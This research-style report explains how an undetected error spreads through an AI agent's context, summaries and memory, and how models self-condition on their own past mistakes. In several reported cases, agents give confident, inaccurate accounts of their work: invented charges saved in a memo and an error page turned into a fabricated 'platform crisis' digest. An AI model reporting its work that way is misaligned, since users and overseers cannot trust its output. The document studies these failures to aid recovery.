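# Restoring an AI agent's context and memory after an undetected error

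## Where an agent keeps its beliefs and how one error spreads through them

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets it act. The model reads text and writes a reply. The harness carries out the actions specified in the reply, such as opening a file, running a query or posting a ledger entry, and returns the result to the model. A task can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and at any step the agent may take in something false, such as a figure from the wrong column or an empty result that it mistakes for success. If the error goes unnoticed, the agent builds on the false item, writes it into its plans and may save it for later jobs. Whoever finds the mistake can often repair the damaged file or database from a backup, but restoring the agent's context and memory also means dealing with the copies inside the agent, which can lead it to make the same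 mistake again in the repaired file.

### The agent loop and its stores

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool, which can take hundreds of rounds.

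Each Codex request resends the conversation so far, and the model's weights do not change during a task. So for recovery, an agent's beliefs about its task are the text that the model will read before it acts. If a false item enters at step 12, the model reads it again at every later step until something removes it. *Context Poisoning*, a help page for users of the coding assistant Roo Code, is named after this persistence.

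Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, sort an agent's state into four stores. A slightly finer division is more useful for recovery:

- The **context window** is the text the model can read when it produces its next step. It has a fixed maximum size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- The **KV cache** is the model's stored internal computation for text it has already read. The server reuses it as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens.
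- The **session history** is the full transcript of the run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- **Working notes** are the plans, scratchpads and files that the agent writes for its own use. Codex, for instance, gives the model a tool for updating a task plan.
- **Long-term memory** is a store outside the context window from which the harness fetches records in later steps or later sessions.
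- The **environment** is whatever the agent acts on: files, databases, web pages, other people's inboxes.

The places where an agent keeps its beliefs overlap somewhat. A notes file, for example, is on the same disk as the files the agent is working on, so restoring that disk may also bring back an older version of the notes.

Material moves between these stores throughout a task. At every step, observations bring a piece of the environment into the context window, and actions change the environment. The harness loads rule files and fetched memories when it assembles a prompt. When the window fills up, it moves older turns out and leaves a summary behind. Memory writes copy items from the context or the history into long-term memory, where a later pass may merge them with other entries. Some harnesses also hand a task and some of the state to a second agent with its own context window. A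 false item can travel along any of these routes, and it tends to change form on the way. For example, a misread number becomes a sentence in a summary, and the sentence then becomes a rule in memory. Shah and Kathrotia, who propose an audit record for every such transfer, point out that when memories are extracted from a summary, its paraphrase errors are stored as facts.

### Errors that raise no alarm

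After an undetected error, the run continues with a plausible result, and no tool, test or harness check signals that anything is wrong. A crash would have stopped the run, and an error message would have entered the context as text the model could react to. Sometimes the tool is at fault, and sometimes the model misreads a correct result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with the first case, where a response is well formed and carries the web's status code for success but contains a wrong number. Ordinary integrity checks are little help in either case because they confirm only that a stored item is intact, and as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an intact item can still be wrong.

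An agent can handle errors that the system reports and still miss unreported ones in the same run. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, an agent had to check when three employees' contracts expired and file an alert listing those that ended before a given date. It found all three dates and recovered when the system rejected one of its field values. It then filed the ticket with a fluent, confident answer whose wording gave no sign that the agent had also made a reasoning error.

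The model can turn an obvious error into one that is hard to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug put a web error page into a cache. The language model downstream read the error text and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. The paper's 22 incidents stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. These figures don't measure how common such failures are, because they come from one system and Wu selected incidents that had a silent phase.

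In the rest of this report, the root error is the first wrong fact or result. A dependent is any later belief, note, memory or decision based on it. The detection delay is the number of steps or the time between the root error and its discovery.

Measured delays between an error and its first visible sign are long compared with the length of the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign came around step 16. The most common cause, at 31%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong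 place before a tool reported a problem at step 23.

Those runs used models from 2025, but newer models show the same pattern. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failures of agents that operate a desktop computer. Mistakes of perception, planning and stopping stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the final step. One agent, auditing subscriptions, skipped seven real payment profiles and invented charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in a saved memo and a draft post, and the screenshots that could have exposed them had dropped out of a window that held only the latest 20. When agents took over their own failed runs without a hint, they noticed that something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

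Noticing an error does not ensure that an agent corrects the belief behind it either. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, yet no response removed the wrong state. Typically the agent made a new plan and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A language model annotated the runs without a human check of agreement, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

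### The accounts example

The examples below all use one invented case. An agent is closing a company's accounts in euros. The company has dollar invoices totalling $1,000,000, and the exchange rate is 1.25 dollars per euro, so the agent should calculate 1,000,000 / 1.25 = €800,000. Instead, it misreads the rate as euros per dollar and multiplies. For simplicity, tax is 20% of revenue.

| Step | Event | What the agent has | What is correct |
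|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Agent reads the exchange rate | 1.25 euros per dollar | 1.25 dollars per euro |
| 15 | Agent records revenue | €1,250,000 | €800,000 |
| 20 | Agent records a tax provision | €250,000 | €160,000 |
| 31 | Agent finishes checking 40 suppliers' bank details | 40 correct results | The same |
| 35 | Harness compacts the history | One summary of all the above | A summary with the right rate and figures |
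| 44 | Agent saves a memory | "Multiply dollar invoices by 1.25" | Divide by the current rate in dollars per euro |
| 60 | A reviewer finds the error and restores the ledger from a backup older than step 15 | See below | |

The root error is the misreading at step 12, and the detection delay is 48 steps. That is well above the medians just given, though EvoCUA-32B, the slowest of the six models that Hu and colleagues tested, took 42 steps on average in the runs where it noticed the error. Revenue, tax and the saved memory are dependents. The supplier checks came after the root error but do not depend on it, because the euro's value does not affect whether a bank account number is correct.

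The figures after step 12 all agree with each other. The revenue is the invoice total times 1.25, and the tax is exactly 20% of the revenue. The revenue and tax are too high by the same factor, 1.25² = 1.5625, so checking one against the other doesn't reveal the error.

Real agents make mistakes of this kind. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) sampled 300 failed attempts at building financial indicators and traced 7.6% of them to a unit-conversion error. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a system treated a share price in Hong Kong dollars as if it were already in renminbi. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine models realistic bookkeeping tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria. The top three models often found the right documents and computed the right intermediate values, then used the wrong basis or source in later steps. None of the 74 failures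 that the team classified involved tool use, so checking for tool errors would have revealed little. Better models may not fix this soon. On the financial spreadsheets of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), stronger agents made far fewer errors in building the financial model but no fewer misreadings.

### What compaction does to the error

At step 35, compaction replaces older parts of the history with a shorter summary to save room. Codex does this once the token count passes a threshold. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction to the summarising model, which is to write "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", with progress, key decisions and next steps. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens.

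The full transcript usually survives in storage, but the agent stops working from it, and each later compaction starts from the previous summary. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain that returning to the full history is expensive and slow. Using Claude Fable 5 to derive a fresh 100,000-token summary from an 800,000-token history would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for every query.

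*KVMem* (2026) points out that because the summary C(H) of a history H discards information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), and a model that sees only the summary cannot tell which of them took place. In the accounts case, let H₁ be the real history, in which the rate document gives dollars per euro, and let H₂ be one in which it gives euros per dollar. Both can be summarized as "converted dollar invoices at 1.25; revenue €1,250,000", which is correct only in H₂. A different summary might have kept the units, and the agent could still reopen the rate document, but nothing in this summary gives it a reason to.

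Summaries also introduce new errors. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from a widely used agent system called OpenClaw. Of the entries listing open tasks, 67.7% had no source in the environment's output or the previous summary. The summariser had inferred them, and the agent could not tell them from established facts. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Their remedy deletes entries that have no source. It would probably not correct the accounts, because the ledger accepted the wrong figure of €1,250,000 and would return it if queried, so the entry does have a source.

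Codex has since switched to compaction that returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. Bolin presents this as more efficient, but an operator cannot read the item to check for a wrong exchange rate.

### What is still wrong at step 60

After the restore, the ledger no longer holds the false revenue or the false tax. Inside the agent, very little has changed:

- The summary in the context window still gives revenue of €1,250,000 and tax of €250,000, and the KV cache may hold computation based on those lines.
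- The plan in the working notes marks both entries as done. That is now false in a second way, since the backup predates them and somebody has to post them again.
- The session history still contains steps 12, 15 and 20 word for word. They do no harm until a search or a resumed session brings them back.
- Long-term memory tells the agent to multiply dollar invoices by 1.25. This copy reaches furthest, because next month's session can fetch it with no sign of where it came from, and by then the rate will have moved as well.

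The agent can repeat the error just by continuing its work. When it goes to finish the tax return, it finds no revenue in the ledger, takes the figure from its summary and posts €1,250,000 again.

The 40 supplier checks were slow and expensive, and their results are correct and worth saving. The invoice total and the 20% tax rate are also correct and worth saving. But the check results are now in the same summary as the false revenue.

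Recovery therefore has three aims: to stop the error from influencing what the agent does next, to keep the valid work, and to keep an accurate record of what happened. The third is easy to overlook. The agent posted wrong figures at steps 15 and 20, the ledger showed them until step 60, and anyone who read it before they were corrected may have passed them on. Without a record of this, the agent cannot warn those readers or explain why the ledger changed.

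The aims conflict. Deleting everything after step 11 removes the false rate, but also the supplier checks and the record of the mistake. Adding a note that the rate was wrong keeps the checks and the record, but leaves the false figures where the model will read them at every step.

Restoring the agent's own state is not always the right fix. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The accounts case is one of the easier ones because the rate document was correct, and the agent may read it correctly the second time.

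## Do a model's own earlier errors cause later ones?

In the accounts example, the wrong exchange rate causes later errors because the agent calculates with it. A language model works by continuing the text in its context, so if that text is full of mistakes, the model may also make more mistakes in general, including on steps that never use the wrong rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this tendency self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

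Whether models self-condition, meaning that seeing their own past errors makes them more likely to err again, affects what can safely stay in an agent's history. If errors spread only through their content, correcting the rate and every figure based on it is enough. If models self-condition, the faulty steps can keep causing new mistakes after every figure is corrected, which is a reason to remove them.

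### Ruling out other causes

Long tasks often fail even when the error rate per step is constant. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. For p = 0.99, this drops below one half at step 69. Self-conditioning is the claim that p itself falls as errors accumulate in the context, but p can also fall, or seem to fall, for other reasons.

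One is length, since models get worse at using a context as it grows, largely regardless of what it contains. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists several studies of this, including one in which just padding the input with whitespace lowered performance.

Correct reasoning from a false premise can also look like self-conditioning. The accounts agent calculated the tax provision correctly, but the result is wrong because the revenue figure it used was wrong.

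If a task is hard for a model, the model will make errors both early and late, so the early errors predict the late ones without causing them.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by writing the history instead of leaving it to the model. The experimenter picks one task and a fixed turn, say turn 100, and prepares several versions of the first 99 turns that are equally long and differ only in how many of the answers are wrong. The model then takes turn 100. Length and task are the same in every version, and difficulty can't explain the earlier errors because the experimenter put them there. To account for false premises, the experimenter must score only whether the model carried out the latest step correctly given what came before.

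### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately easy task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If D is the dictionary, kₜ the word at turn t and Sₜ the total, then

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ], with S₀ = 0.

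The model needs no outside knowledge and no plan. It gets credit for a turn if it updates the previous total correctly, even when the previous total was wrong. Suppose the true total is 57, the history gives 60, and the next word is worth −20. Then 40 counts as correct, although the true total is now 37.

Sinha and colleagues first let the models run by themselves. They used two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That failure rate corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, below the near-perfect accuracy of the first turn. The scores for individual turns confirmed that accuracy fell as the task went on.

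They then edited the histories to vary the share of wrong answers. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length, task and scoring were the same throughout, so this further drop is self-conditioning.

Model size affected the two drops differently. When the history was correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect, so length alone had little effect on them up to that point. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and larger models were, if anything, more susceptible to this effect.

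Models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering behaved differently. In the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the tendency to simply continue the text. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn more or less afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

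Merely asking a model to think step by step did not have the same effect. The Gemma3 models kept self-conditioning when their histories contained written-out reasoning. A prompt to re-check the previous total before each turn helped Gemma3 early on but used up the context window faster, and the thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B improved as the experimenters cut the number of recent turns it could see. This suits a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but most real tasks need more of the history.

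The task is artificial, and an easier one may never trigger the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* had Qwen3 models of the same sizes keep a written counter that only ever went up by one, and the counter stayed accurate. If a model makes no errors, it has none to condition on. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) ran a model through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the one before, and they present the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors and self-conditioning. They made the basic operations reliable by sampling several answers and taking the most common one, so the experiment better supports keeping errors out of the history than any claim about how a model behaves once they are in it.

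For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that another team had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until they failed. They judged that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). Judgements from transcripts can't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

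### Failed actions in an agent's history

In *The Cost of Failure* (November 2026), Wang, An and colleagues ran a controlled test in ALFWorld, where an agent walks around a simulated house and moves objects. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one, two or three failed actions, with their error messages, into the history. The inserted actions did not change the house or use up any of the agent's remaining moves. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions at a quarter and at half of the run.

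| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

Failed actions lower later performance more than their length alone would, but only by 2 to 4 points. This extra loss hardly grows with the number of failures. Most of the difference between one inserted turn and three comes from the added text.

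In ordinary runs, by comparison, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when no actions failed, and 6.7% of the time when failures and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Most of this 33-point gap seems to come from hard tasks and from runs that were already going badly, though the comparison isn't exact because three inserted failures make up much less than 40% of a history.

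Deleting the most recent failed action also raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The second figure comes from a different set of runs, and deletion shortens the context, so the larger gain doesn't mean that the second failure caused most of the harm.

These failures all came with an error message. A silent error, like the misread exchange rate, leaves a plausible answer in the history. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a closer case by giving models a question together with a record of the same question and a wrong answer, presented as the model's own earlier reply. Nothing in the record marked the answer as wrong, unlike in studies of contextual drag, where a failed attempt influences a model even when it is known to be wrong. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% across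 GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On coding problems, five wrong replies in the history lowered accuracy by 36%.

In smaller open models, the loss grew from 10–42% after one wrong reply to 24–62% after five. Much of this loss came from models copying the wrong answers in their history. On graduate-level science questions with four options, 75–99% of the models' wrong answers after ten wrong replies matched the option planted in the history. The experimenters had picked that option at random, so it wasn't an error the models were especially likely to make. Doing well on a question without the history also did little to prevent a model from getting it wrong with the history.

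These losses are far larger than those in ALFWorld, probably because the model faced the same question again and could reuse the old answer. An agent is in a similar position when it returns to a figure it has already worked out, but the ALFWorld result is likely the better guide when it moves on to new work.

### Taking out the assistant's own replies

If earlier replies do this much harm, perhaps the harness should leave them out. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten rounds long. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

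One-sentence summaries of the old replies worked about as well as the full replies for three of the four models, and so did keeping only the latest exchange. Replacing every reply with a placeholder while keeping all the user's messages did worse, with comparable quality for only one model. "Comparable" is a fairly generous standard here, since it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Deleting everything except the current message was clearly worse for all four. In the main experiment, the old replies came from the original chatbots. When Huang and colleagues fed each model its own replies instead, the placeholder version often did about as well as the full history.

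How much a model's earlier replies matter depends on the user's message. About 36% of the later user messages made sense on their own, and the models did only slightly worse on those without their earlier replies. The models needed the replies when a user referred back to one, for example to complain that the second reference it had given didn't work. Removing the replies sometimes helped. In one conversation, a user who had received code for one clustering method asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code when the old reply was in its context, but wrote correct code when the reply was removed.

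Removing the model's old replies also helped on 103 maths word problems that the user revealed piece by piece. Laban and colleagues had earlier shown that models do much worse on such problems than when they see the whole question at once, mainly because they guess at missing details and commit to an answer too early. Removal recovered part of this loss. In at least some cases, it helped because the old replies contained a false premise, such as a detail that the model had invented in an early turn and used until the end.

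Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, where material from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. They found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14%. To check whether length was the cause, they took 96 of these cases, replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. None of the new answers showed the problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the old replies left the model with nothing to carry over and made a count of zero close to guaranteed. The test shows where the carried-over material came from, but it doesn't measure whether the model made fewer mistakes overall.

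The most useful result for an agent is that a short summary of past work can often replace the full text without much loss. However, the summary can preserve a root error just as well as the full text, as in the accounts example.

### Isolating steps instead of shortening the context

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared two ways of showing a model less of its own work. The main puzzle is Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue pieces on a row of 2n + 1 cells must swap ends in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt includes the winning strategy, so the model only has to carry it out.

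In the first method, the model makes as many moves as it can in one reply, and a new prompt then gives it only the current board. This keeps the context short, but within each reply the model still reads its own earlier moves. In the second method, the model makes each move in a separate call that contains only the rules, the strategy and the board.

Isolating each move in its own call generally worked better, including for models that reason before answering. So a short context is not enough, and whether the model can see its recent steps also matters. This comparison is less clean than the running-sum experiment, because a call for one move also requires less work from the model than a call for many.

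GPT-5.2 was an exception, doing better on larger puzzles when it could make several moves in a row. Pushkin and Abbé attribute this to what they call positive conditioning, meaning that GPT-5.2 tended to stay right if the first move in a sequence was right. At n = 15, it got the hardest move right half of the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Correct steps in the context can evidently help a model much as wrong ones can hurt it, so wiping the whole history can worsen performance even when the model doesn't need any of the information in it.

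Isolation also keeps a model from noticing earlier errors, because it sees only the current board and carries on from whatever position it receives. Repeating each call and taking a vote doesn't solve this, because the errors are concentrated on a few hard moves where the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11 but only 16% at n = 12. LEAD, the method the paper is named after, has the model play eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, and then takes a vote. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13, where it used about 15 times as many tokens as plain isolation.

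### When an early error leaves the agent in the wrong place

Early errors can do the most damage even without self-conditioning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links between items in a knowledge graph, a network of facts. They plotted success against the position of the first error. An agent that always chose the link with the best immediate score usually went wrong within the first few steps and rarely recovered. Keeping eight candidate paths open delayed the first error but did not prevent it. When the agent simulated two steps ahead before each choice, it recovered much more often, wherever the first error occurred.

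The researchers then forced the first step. All three methods did equally well when it was correct and failed when it looked attractive but led nowhere.

They blame greedy choice, and their proof of how bad it can be doesn't involve a history of errors. Suppose an agent can choose action a, which has the higher immediate score but leads to a dead end worth 0, or action b, which leads to a reward of M. An agent that goes by the immediate score gets 0 however large M is. Cleaning the transcript would help little if the agent stayed at the same point in the graph and chose the same way. So a plot of success by first-error position can't show by itself whether the text, the agent's situation or its decision rule causes the failures.

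### Why would a model follow its own errors?

The leading explanation is that models imitate their own errors. They learn to predict likely text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same ability lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. This would explain why scale doesn't help, since larger models are better at picking up patterns from context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small agents that repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail. It connects this to a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again.

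Nam and colleagues' results also fit. The effect grew with the number of repetitions and occurred with correct answers too. After being shown one working solution to a coding problem, models wrote a narrower range of solutions. But literal copying can't fully explain the running-sum results, because each turn of that task calls for a new number. The model would have to be imitating something more general, such as the habit of giving unreliable answers.

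A second explanation is consistency: a model sticks to positions it has already taken. This idea goes back to at least 2023, when Muru Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations can snowball, with a model giving a wrong answer and then making further false statements to support it. If consistency is the cause, an error should do more harm when it appears in the transcript as the model's own than when the same error appears as someone else's.

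Nam and colleagues tested whether earlier text sways a model more when it appears as the model's own reply than when it appears as the user's, and the results were mixed. On controversial questions, models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. On spatial reasoning the two differed little (a loss of 37% against 39%), and on coding a single wrong suggestion from the user did more damage than five wrong replies from the model. Models tend to agree with users, so the user is a poor neutral comparison. A better test would attribute the error to a third party, such as another program.

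Nor do models always stand by an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted mistakes in the middle of models' written reasoning and let them continue. In 45% of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, in 27% it corrected the mistake, and in 28% it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. (A simpler way of classifying the results put the last figure at 43%.)

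The third explanation is that training data contains few examples of an error followed by its correction, because people who notice a mistake while writing usually delete it. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for a related problem, exposure bias, in which a model trained on clean text has to continue its own flawed output.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the idea on small models and computer-generated maths problems. They trained some models from the start on solutions in which up to half of the steps contained an error followed immediately by a correction. These models became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, and they did not learn to make errors. Adding the corrections later, by fine-tuning only a small part of the model, did not significantly improve accuracy. Detecting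 errors was much easier. A simple classifier could often detect a mistake from the internal state of a model trained only on correct solutions, just after the model had made it, even though the model had not learned to act on that information.

Nam and colleagues also trained models on conversations with planted errors. When the context contained the model's wrong replies, this training raised accuracy by 43% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains did not reliably carry over when a model made several attempts in a row and had to recover from mistakes it had actually made.

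The training-data and imitation explanations are compatible, because training determines which patterns a model learns to continue. An experiment like the running sum would distinguish imitation from consistency if it kept the wrong totals the same and changed only their apparent source. Accuracy should drop more when the model seems to have written the totals if consistency is the cause, and by the same amount regardless of the apparent source if imitation is.

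### Whether the effect has shrunk

The newest model in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the first half of 2026, so they don't show whether self-conditioning is weaker in models released since.

The thinking-mode result is the best reason to think so, since most leading models now reason before they answer, but it comes from one family of models on one task. In Nam and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned before answering, and planted errors still lowered its accuracy. GPT-5.2 carried material over from old replies in 14% of cases, even while reasoning.

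The running sum may be an unusually easy task for recovering from earlier errors. The dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the prompt, so a model could recompute the total without relying on its old answers. After compaction, the accounts agent can do this only if it goes back to the rate document.

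## Adding a correction and leaving the history in place

The simplest way to correct an agent's beliefs is to send it another message. In the accounts example, the reviewer who finds the error at step 60 could write that the rate is 1.25 dollars per euro, not 1.25 euros per dollar. The harness appends this message to the context and changes nothing else, so the old summary remains in the context.

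Adding a correction takes little compute and preserves the full history, and the server can keep using the KV cache. Any user can do it without checkpoints or special tools.

Whether it works depends on four premises:

- The model reads the correction whenever it matters, including in later sessions.
- It links the correction to the right earlier statement.
- It updates everything it derived from that statement and leaves the rest alone.
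- It acts on the updated beliefs and does not slip back.

### Reading the correction and linking it to the error

While the correction is in the context window, the model reads it at every step. Compaction may produce a summary that keeps the old figure but omits the correction.

In long-term memory, the error and its correction become competing records. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a store that holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later record, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A search for the cyclist's current team matches both about equally well, so small differences in wording determine which one it returns. On a set of real facts, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Marking the old record as invalid helps only if the search checks the mark. Graphiti, a memory system in the same benchmark, marks outdated facts when new ones arrive, but its default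 search doesn't check the marks. So if the accounts agent's memory holds an instruction to multiply by the rate, adding a later instruction to divide would not reliably override it.

A model can easily link a correction to the error when the correction names the exchange rate, but this is much harder when the message only tells the model to look out for mistakes. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems together with plausible but wrong equations, and told them to correct anything false. The models corrected the equations less than half of the time, although they could solve the same problems without them. The models were from 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but naming the false statement takes only one sentence.

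### Updating what followed from the error

Suppose the accounts agent had also concluded that the company needs an audit, because its revenue is above the €700,000 threshold. The revenue figure it used was wrong, but the correct figure, €800,000, is also above the threshold, so the conclusion still holds. A model that handles corrections well has to change the tax provision and keep the conclusion that an audit is needed.

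Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still correct because it has the highest score. In other examples, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

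Ten open-weight models all answered the first question correctly. After the user withdrew a reason, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason. The gap was similar on FOLIO, a set of logic problems that the models found harder to begin with, at 81.3% against 30.9%.

Letting the models write a short line of reasoning first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions helped less. Across four datasets, telling models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay, and a general reminder to be accurate improved it by 1.4. Fine-tuning on a task nearly solved it in some cases, but training on the selection task improved the others by only 2 to 6 points. The largest model had 32 billion parameters and none reasoned at length,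 so the best current models may well do better. Still, the result suggests that a correction can make an agent throw away valid work.

Models also make the opposite mistake of keeping beliefs they should drop. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers then asked whether the user still cycles, requested a bicycle maintenance plan as if nothing had changed, or asked for a commuting plan. The best model handled 55.2% of such queries correctly. Models often accepted requests that assumed the old situation, and systems that retrieved the new information often failed to act on it.

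In these conversations nobody states that the old belief is wrong, so an explicit correction should work better. But if the message corrects only the exchange rate, the model still has to infer that the tax provision is wrong too. The agent's own plan marks both entries as done, so it works like a request that assumes the old situation.

### Contextual drag

A model can be influenced by a passage even when it knows the passage is wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that a failed attempt in the context makes a model's next attempt more likely to contain similar errors. They tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of knowledge and science questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, a number puzzle.

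The failed attempts, or drafts, had to be good enough to mislead. For each task, the researchers ran eight open-weight models without drafts, picked the three best and used their wrong solutions. They kept only problems for which these three models produced at least two correct and two incorrect solutions, so every problem was solvable but not easy. Each model then tried each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. When the researchers included a draft, they used the prompt to instruct the model to check it step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

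On the maths problems, one or two wrong drafts typically lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% with one wrong draft, while GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%.

This contrast is weaker evidence for the strength of frontier models than it seems. The AIME 2024 set has only ten problems, which the researchers chose because they were hard for the open-weight models, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had little trouble with them in any condition. On the two sets from 2025, GPT-5 lost about 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro's reported scores on AIME 2025 match those of Gemini 2.5 Pro to two decimals in all three conditions, which may be a copying error. The researchers tested these models only on maths because of the cost.

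For GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction to check the draft seems to have done more damage than the draft. When the researchers removed the instruction but left the wrong draft in place, the model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024, so the draft alone accounts for about 11 of the 34 points lost. Qwen3-32B, however, did worse on science questions without the instruction, scoring 22.7% instead of 34.2%.

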